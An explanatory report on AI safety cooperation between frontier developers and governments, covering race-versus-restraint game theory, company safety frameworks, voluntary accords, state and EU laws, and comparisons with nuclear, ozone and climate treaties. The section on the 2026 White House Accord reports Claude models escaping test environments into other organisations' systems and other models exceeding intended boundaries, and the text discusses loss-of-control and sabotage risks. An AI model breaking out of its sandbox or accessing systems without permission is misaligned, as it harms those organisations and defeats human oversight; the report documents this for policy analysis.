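# Cooperation between AI developers and governments on safety, compared with nuclear, ozone and climate agreements

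## AI developers, governments and why cooperation on safety is hard

Cooperation on AI safety is the effort by the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that host them, to agree on how to test those systems, when to hold them back and whom to warn when something goes wrong. Almost all of it dates from 2023 or later, and most of it is voluntary. The dangers it addresses range from criminals using AI to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control. People who design rules for AI tend to borrow from earlier treaties on shared technological dangers, namely those on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, climate change and chemical weapons. The results of these treaties varied widely. The ozone treaty has nearly eliminated the chemicals it covers, while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after the first climate treaty.

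### The parties

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. There are only a handful, because training at that level takes vast amounts of computing power. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking), with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that opponents of a pause cite this plan as a sign that China would carry on alone.

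AI developers' home governments want AI to be safe, but they also want the most powerful AI to be built in their own countries first. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia at the White House meeting. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Developers have the same competing aims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI development must slow and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful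 AI first.

Most of the world's governments host no frontier developer. They would suffer from an AI-designed pathogen or a runaway cyberattack, but they have little say over the companies that might cause one. In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for a first global dialogue on AI governance, a few weeks after AI executives joined G7 leaders at Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects the reasons researchers give for wanting international agreements on top of national laws: harm from AI crosses borders, checking compliance means following a global chip supply chain, and competing states may neglect safety.

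### What a safety framework contains

A frontier AI developer makes many of its promises about its own conduct in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the idea, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

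The ninth version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its core is a table of four capabilities that call for stronger precautions:

- helping people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- standing in for the few world-class experts whom a well-funded team would need to invent new ones
- having enough access and independence inside important organisations to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely
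- automating research, above all research on AI itself, or speeding it up dramatically

For each capability, Anthropic's policy sets out what the company plans to do alone and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For automated research, its own plan includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. The industry-wide recommendation is much harder to meet, because it calls for a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not steal the model and that even the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and names an officer responsible for carrying out the policy. That officer and the chief executive decide whether the precautions are sufficient. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other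 companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve the report.

Applying such a framework takes considerable judgment. Anthropic counts the research threshold as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects two years' worth of AI progress in one year, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate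 of progress. The policy does not automatically stop development at that point, and the company was still "evaluating the implications".

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were stricter on paper. Until February 2026, the company promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped the promise because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which careless developers "would set the pace" if one developer paused and others carried on with weak safeguards. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold in two cases. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay the model until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show its own risks are contained, and it cannot yet match their precautions.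 If close rivals are careless, it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to doing so. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. That may well be right, but Anthropic's restraint now depends on evidence about other companies, which it concedes it will often lack.

### Why each side races

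A simple game shows how the collective action problem arises. Two developers (or two countries) each choose between racing and restraint, which means moving slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a player, combining profit, influence and security.

| Choices | Payoffs | Payoffs after a shared loss of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
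| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 0.5 each |

In the middle column, a player whose rival restrains earns 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, racing earns 2 and restraint 1. Racing is better by one point either way, so two sensible players both race and earn 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking does not help, because a player who believes the other's promise to restrain still gains by breaking its own.

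The middle column leaves out the risk of an AI disaster, which would harm both players. Suppose that if either player races, this risk lowers both players' payoffs by 1.5 on average. Racing against a restrained rival then earns 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing against a rival who also races still earns more than restraint does, 0.5 against −0.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

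Let *p* be the probability a player assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint then has an expected value of 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*), or 3.5*p* − 0.5, and racing has an expected value of 2.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 0.5. Restraint does at least as well as racing when 1.5*p* is 1 or more, which means *p* must be at least two-thirds.

The two-thirds figure depends on the numbers chosen. With a shared loss of size *L*, the required confidence is 1/*L*, so a loss of 2 lowers it to one half and a loss of 4 to one quarter. If the loss is below 1, racing is the better choice however much the players trust each other. The required confidence never reaches zero, however large the loss, because once the rival races, the damage is done and holding back only adds a competitive defeat.

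This second game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Researchers have long used both games to study arms races. The political scientist Robert Jervis used both to analyse rivalry between states in 1978, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' precautions once it has strong evidence of them fits the stag hunt, in which a player does best to cooperate when it is confident that the others will.

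### What the simple game leaves out

The table applies only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and plenty of people in the industry would dispute that they do. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, while two safe ones earn 1 each. Over a whole race, a player in an always-safe pair collects 59 points on average, and a player in an always-unsafe pair collects 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. The pair therefore does better by being safe only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%. Someone who puts that chance at 2% would see racing as the sensible choice for both companies, with no dilemma to solve. Much of the argument over slowing AI is about how likely disaster is, and more trust between the players would not settle it.

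In the table, the loss is also the same whether one side races or both do. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in a game between two states seeking superintelligence. A state that races is more likely to win, but a win then carries a 15% chance that it loses control of what it has built. Losing control harms both sides, and the harm is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. A state that pauses may still win, and then wins safely, so pausing does some good even against a rival that races. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that it is rational to join a rival's pause once the harm exceeds about 1.6, and to pause whatever the rival does once it exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the two thresholds fall to roughly 0.8 and 5.9.

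One argument is that governments are taking the potential harm more seriously, as shown by open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These are decent evidence of alarm, but weaker evidence that any head of government fears losing control of AI more than losing to a rival. The tone of the White House accord suggests the opposite.

Real developers can also watch each other and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm moves ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they pace themselves without government intervention. At intermediate levels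 of hazard, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, as in a dynamic version of the stag hunt. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but does not rule out a race, even when it nearly keeps up with the maximum speed of development. Secrecy makes breaking a pact more tempting, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

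On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back alone makes no sense. Amodei would answer that the payoffs are incomplete, because careful companies attract talented staff and competitors then copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He also rejects a halt to development itself as infeasible and undesirable. A pause in releases costs revenue, but by itself it doesn't show rivals whether work inside the company has slowed.

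There are also more than two players, and they are not equals. Roussel and colleagues expect each additional state to make a joint pause harder, and they find cases in which a cautious leader pauses while a laggard races to overtake it. Each country contains many companies, agencies and politicians, and some of the politicians face an election before any treaty would bring benefits. The table leaves out the states that host no developer, which make no move but share the loss. A company that weighs only its own share of a disaster will race in situations where stopping would be better for the world as a whole.

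### Four earlier treaty systems

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 member states. It limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and promises the others peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has about 180 members. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects civilian nuclear material to detect its diversion to weapons.

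Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it took effect in 1989. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every United Nations member state has ratified it.

Nearly every state joined the 1992 framework convention on climate change, which aims to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but sets no binding national limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in force from 2005, set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party sets its own target and others examine it, a system known as pledge and review. Almost all states joined, though the United States left for the second time in January 2026.

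The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its 193 parties may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they hold. An organisation in The Hague carries out inspections. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

### The working parts of an agreement

These treaties cover very different things but share a few parts, and the game helps show what each part is for. Shared facts about the danger come first, because players who estimate the common loss at below 1 will race whatever anyone promises. Limits define what counts as restraint, so both sides can tell whether someone has exceeded them. Incentives change the payoffs. In the game with the shared loss, guaranteeing an extra 0.5 to any player who restrains alone would cut the required confidence from two-thirds to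 one half.

Inspection can give a government more confidence that its rival is holding back. A government that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will race, but it will hold back if inspectors' reports persuade it that the odds of restraint are better than two to one. Incident warnings let one side learn from another's accident before repeating it, and they make a rival less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Enforcement makes racing less attractive. Even in the original prisoner's dilemma, a dependable penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make restraint the better choice without any trust, but no existing body could impose one on both American and Chinese developers.

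## What AI developers and governments have agreed since 2023

Developers and governments have made half a dozen sets of safety commitments since 2023, and most can be broken with no penalty except damage to reputation. The European Union and a few US states are among the jurisdictions that back their rules with fines. The voluntary commitments still matter because lawmakers later copied much of what companies had first promised.

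### White House, Bletchley and Seoul

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Biden's administration, according to Longterm Wiki's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary AI Safety Commitments from Leading AI Companies*. They promised to test their models before release by having staff and outside experts attack them, and to tell governments and each other what they learned about dangers. They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy) and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

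Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple did in July 2024. The promises about specific models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and they were to last until laws on the same subjects took effect. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, can pursue a company that deceives its customers, and clearly breaking a public promise might count as deception. But it would be nearly impossible to prove in court that a company had broken a promise to prioritise research.

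In November 2023, twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. They agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, by design or by accident, and agreed to study the risks together and write their own policies in response. The declaration put no duties on companies, and its wording is so general that a government could hardly breach it. It mattered mainly because the United States and China both signed it, accepting the same description of the danger.

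Companies made much more specific commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that stated how much risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the model's risk below that threshold.

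Taken literally, the wording of the Seoul commitments is stricter than anything in the two company accords of 2026. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unconditional promise about its own models' risk is hard to reconcile with that wording. The commitments, however, contain no penalty and no procedure for raising the question.

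The summits have since moved away from safety. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley with the later New Delhi declaration, whose signers stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that leave room for innovation.

### Testing by government institutes

Only the early promises about testing gave outsiders something to examine. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States soon founded its own. They are now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute at first relied on a loose promise several companies made at Bletchley to let governments test their models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's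 upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that CAISI examines their unreleased models for cybersecurity risks, misuse and wider threats to national security. CAISI can tell a developer what it finds, but the agreements are voluntary and give it no power to stop a release.

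Over the summer the White House developed a further review process, and its status is disputed. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Officials then drew up a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Forlini reported that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and would share details only with a select group of companies (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy about that (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In September a coalition of advocacy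 groups asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process works like a licensing system that Congress never explicitly authorized. It says the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the developer may release it. Companies officially choose whether to take part, but how free that choice is depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and outsiders cannot judge this while the terms are secret. Secrecy also makes public exposure, the usual sanction for breaking a voluntary promise, less likely.

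### The White House Accord, layer by layer

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models got beyond their intended boundaries, as Mascellino recounts. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI of every kind, and an order of the same day directs federal agencies to use it. The accord is about a page long and consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits".

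The first layer is internal controls, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the wording, which covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and commits companies to ensuring that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The controls apply during training as well as deployment, which goes further than testing just before release. This matters because a model can do damage from inside a company before any customer has used it. But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and each company decides for itself which controls are good enough.

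An internal team then checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes any faults. Banks have long had a similar arrangement, in which one group takes risks and another oversees them. It works only if the second group can stand up to the first. Under the accord, companies are to "empower" the team, but the team need not be independent of the managers whose product it might delay.

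For the third layer, each company picks an outside auditor or evaluator. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are strong enough, so a company with weak controls would pass if they worked as designed. The auditor does not have to publish its findings or send them to the government.

Reports from the auditors and the internal teams go no further than a committee of independent board members, which must see that the company fixes any problems. Directors have strong reasons to prevent an accident that would ruin their company, but less reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on people elsewhere.

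Breaking the accord carries no legal penalty. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law one day, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Newsweek's commentary, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), mocked Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding", arguing that people hardly associate morality with corporate boardrooms. The signers disagreed about how much they had settled. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility"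 for safety, Basu reports.

No Chinese company took part. That week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups signed as well, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

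The declaration is open to new signers, and the list soon changed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but does not include Sakana AI. The published texts also differ by one word. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas where the signers want urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it.

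The signers made three broad commitments. They would build a common framework for testing frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Companies would comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Everyone would share information about serious incidents and help build rapid alert systems.

The promises vary in strength. Developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is probably the most useful in the document. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a developer could keep this promise without changing anything. They only "recognize" the importance of internal rules on continuous risk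 management and real-time monitoring. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, but only recognize a need for clearer laws on legal responsibility for large-scale damage.

The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. xAI is also not on the list of signatories, so Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies to have signed both the Paris Call and the White House Accord. Seven weeks earlier, leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not join them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

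CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The call contains no shared limits on risk. Neither accord provides for embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access like an employee's, or for a capability limit that developers would promise not to pass until they met stated safety conditions.

### What is law

The European Union's AI Act has the heaviest penalties of any law aimed at frontier developers. Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a new general-purpose AI model in the EU has had to document it, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. More duties apply to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents to the European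 Commission's AI Office.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to much of what a voluntary safety framework contains. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. From August 2026, under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

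California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the companies. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. This fixes the biggest weakness of the Seoul commitments, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to make the next version of their framework vaguer.

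New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The White House Accord also asks for outside audits, but Illinois will require them by law.

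The state fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the California and New York rules begin to apply, and the largest developers earn many times that threshold. A public finding that it broke the law probably worries a company more, because customers, investors and people suing it could all use the finding.

There are also federal proposals. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published a blueprint for a national framework in June 2026, the same week that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

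### How well companies kept earlier promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 signers of the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

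The 11 companies that scored zero may still have guarded their weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public, and some signers had no frontier model worth stealing. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if outsiders can't observe whether it is kept, and reassuring rivals is one of the main purposes of a safety agreement.

The record on Seoul is similarly mixed. Several signers, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework by the February 2025 deadline, and xAI had published only a draft. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%.

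This standard is demanding, and it measures what companies wrote rather than what they did. Almost no framework put a number on the risk the company would tolerate or specified a capability that would make it pause development, although the Seoul signers had promised to define the point at which risk becomes intolerable.

### The case for voluntary accords, and against

Speed is the best argument for voluntary accords. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect more than four years later. The White House Accord came less than three weeks after one of Anthropic's incident disclosures. Voluntary accords are also easier to revise. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered very few models when negotiators settled on it, and developers now pass it routinely. Companies that meet regularly can change a voluntary standard as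 soon as they agree it is out of date. A company can also sign an international declaration without waiting for its government, as Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI did in Paris.

Supporters can also point out that the Seoul signers turned Anthropic's idea of a safety framework into a common promise, and that the EU and California then gave it legal force. Lawmakers could build on a practice that companies had already shown they could carry out.

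Critics answer that companies can sign the accords within weeks because the accords require so little. Companies choose their own thresholds and auditors and face no penalty. A government that wants to avoid legislating can then cite the signatures as proof that it has acted, and Sacks's reaction to the White House Accord suggests that this danger is real. Anthropic's retreat in February also showed how easily a company can withdraw a promise that its competitors have not matched.

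The critics have the stronger argument when a promise is hard to keep. Without enforcement, such a promise helps only if it makes each side more confident that the other is showing restraint. Audit reports that stay inside the company cannot provide that confidence. The Paris signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, which may help a little. The White House Accord contains no such promise, although publishing the audits would require no new law.

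| Commitment | Who takes part | Main promise or duty | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | Testing, security, disclosure | Nobody | Reputation |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Study the risks together | Nobody | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a framework, hold back models above its risk threshold | Each company | Reputation |
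| US testing agreements, from 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Early access to new models | CAISI | No fine |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 companies | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company picks | Reputation |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | Outside evaluators "where appropriate" | Reputation |
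| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | Developers offering models in the EU | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| State laws: California (2026), New York and Illinois (2027) | Large frontier developers | Frameworks and incident reports, plus yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | State officials, and auditors in Illinois | Up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |

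## How AI differs from nuclear weapons, ozone and climate as a problem

Proposals for firmer agreements on AI often start from an older treaty. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both suggested an international agency for AI along the lines of the IAEA. Whether such an agency would work depends on whether AI has the particular features that the IAEA relies on, not on how many features AI shares with nuclear weapons.

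### When a lesson carries over

A mechanism that worked in one treaty should work in another only if the conditions it relied on are present there too. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) concludes that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that someone can monitor and control. For AI that may pose great risks but is easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering instead. The right model can therefore change as AI becomes cheaper to acquire and use.

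The NPT offers countries nuclear energy in return for forgoing the bomb. This bargain depends on suppliers being able to share the peaceful part of the technology and withhold the dangerous part. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium itself. The United States seeks such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

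The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier than Klyman and Piliero suggest. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian use. An AI developer can also draw part of such a line by keeping a model's weights and letting customers use the model over the internet. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off people who keep making them. So AI meets the condition poorly, but fails it completely only once someone publishes or steals the weights.

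### Four problems side by side

The table compares advanced AI with three problems covered by older treaties, namely nuclear weapons, ozone depletion and climate change. The ozone column describes the problem as it stood in the 1980s, when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol.

| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Greenhouse gases | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
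| Number of actors | Nine armed states | A few dozen producers, many thousands of business users | Every country, billions of emitters | A handful of frontier developers, many more adapting and using models |
| Ownership | State | Mostly private | Companies, states and households | Mostly private |
| Visibility | Bomb materials leave traces | Gases measurable in the air | Fuel use recorded, large sources visible from space | Big data centres visible, the work inside them hidden |
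| Ease of copying | Hard without scarce materials | Needs a chemical plant | Anyone can burn fuel | Hard to train, easy to copy once trained |
| Substitutes | An ally's protection, for some states | Available for most uses within about a decade | Good for electricity and cars, poor for steel and flying | Weaker or narrower models, for some tasks |
| Speed of change | Slow since the 1960s | Slow | Slow | New models every few months |
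| Peaceful value | Moderate, partly separable from weapons | Moderate | Very high | Very high, hard to separate from the danger |
| Who is harmed | Countries at war, or everyone in a large war | Everyone | Everyone, poorer countries and later generations most | Victims of misuse, or everyone if people lose control |

A government that signs an AI treaty would mostly be promising to restrain companies, whereas one that signs a nuclear treaty is promising to restrain itself. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable AI models from 2023 in which companies had built 51 and governments two. Private investment also makes AI development more expensive to stop. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project, the US wartime atomic bomb programme, would not have caused a stock market crash. But private ownership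 has one advantage for a treaty, because a government can inspect and fine a company on its own territory, which it can't do to another nuclear power.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress that nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can detect minute traces of these materials. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide, but from outside it looks much the same whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

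The biggest difference is probably that AI models are easy to copy. Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border attracts attention, whereas a thief can send a model's weights over a network. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than it took to train. Once a developer has released a model openly, others can also cheaply remove its safety features by fine-tuning it (training it a little further on new data).

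**Speed of change.** IAEA safeguards are based on fixed amounts of material: 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A policy brief by PRCP (2024), a peace research centre in Prague, notes that an equivalent amount of compute would keep changing, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If they halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ within five years to rule out models of the same ability. A number like this in the main text of an AI treaty would soon be out of date.

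AI, like fossil fuels, has a broad range of peaceful uses. Fossil fuels supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, which is a large part of why climate agreements have been so much harder to keep than the ozone treaty. Nuclear power supplies less than 10%, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). By the article's account, a country's first nuclear weapon also transforms its position immediately, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The NPT could draw its line at having a bomb, but AI development has no similarly clear threshold. A breakthrough to superintelligence might create one, according to the article, by giving its inventor a lasting lead.

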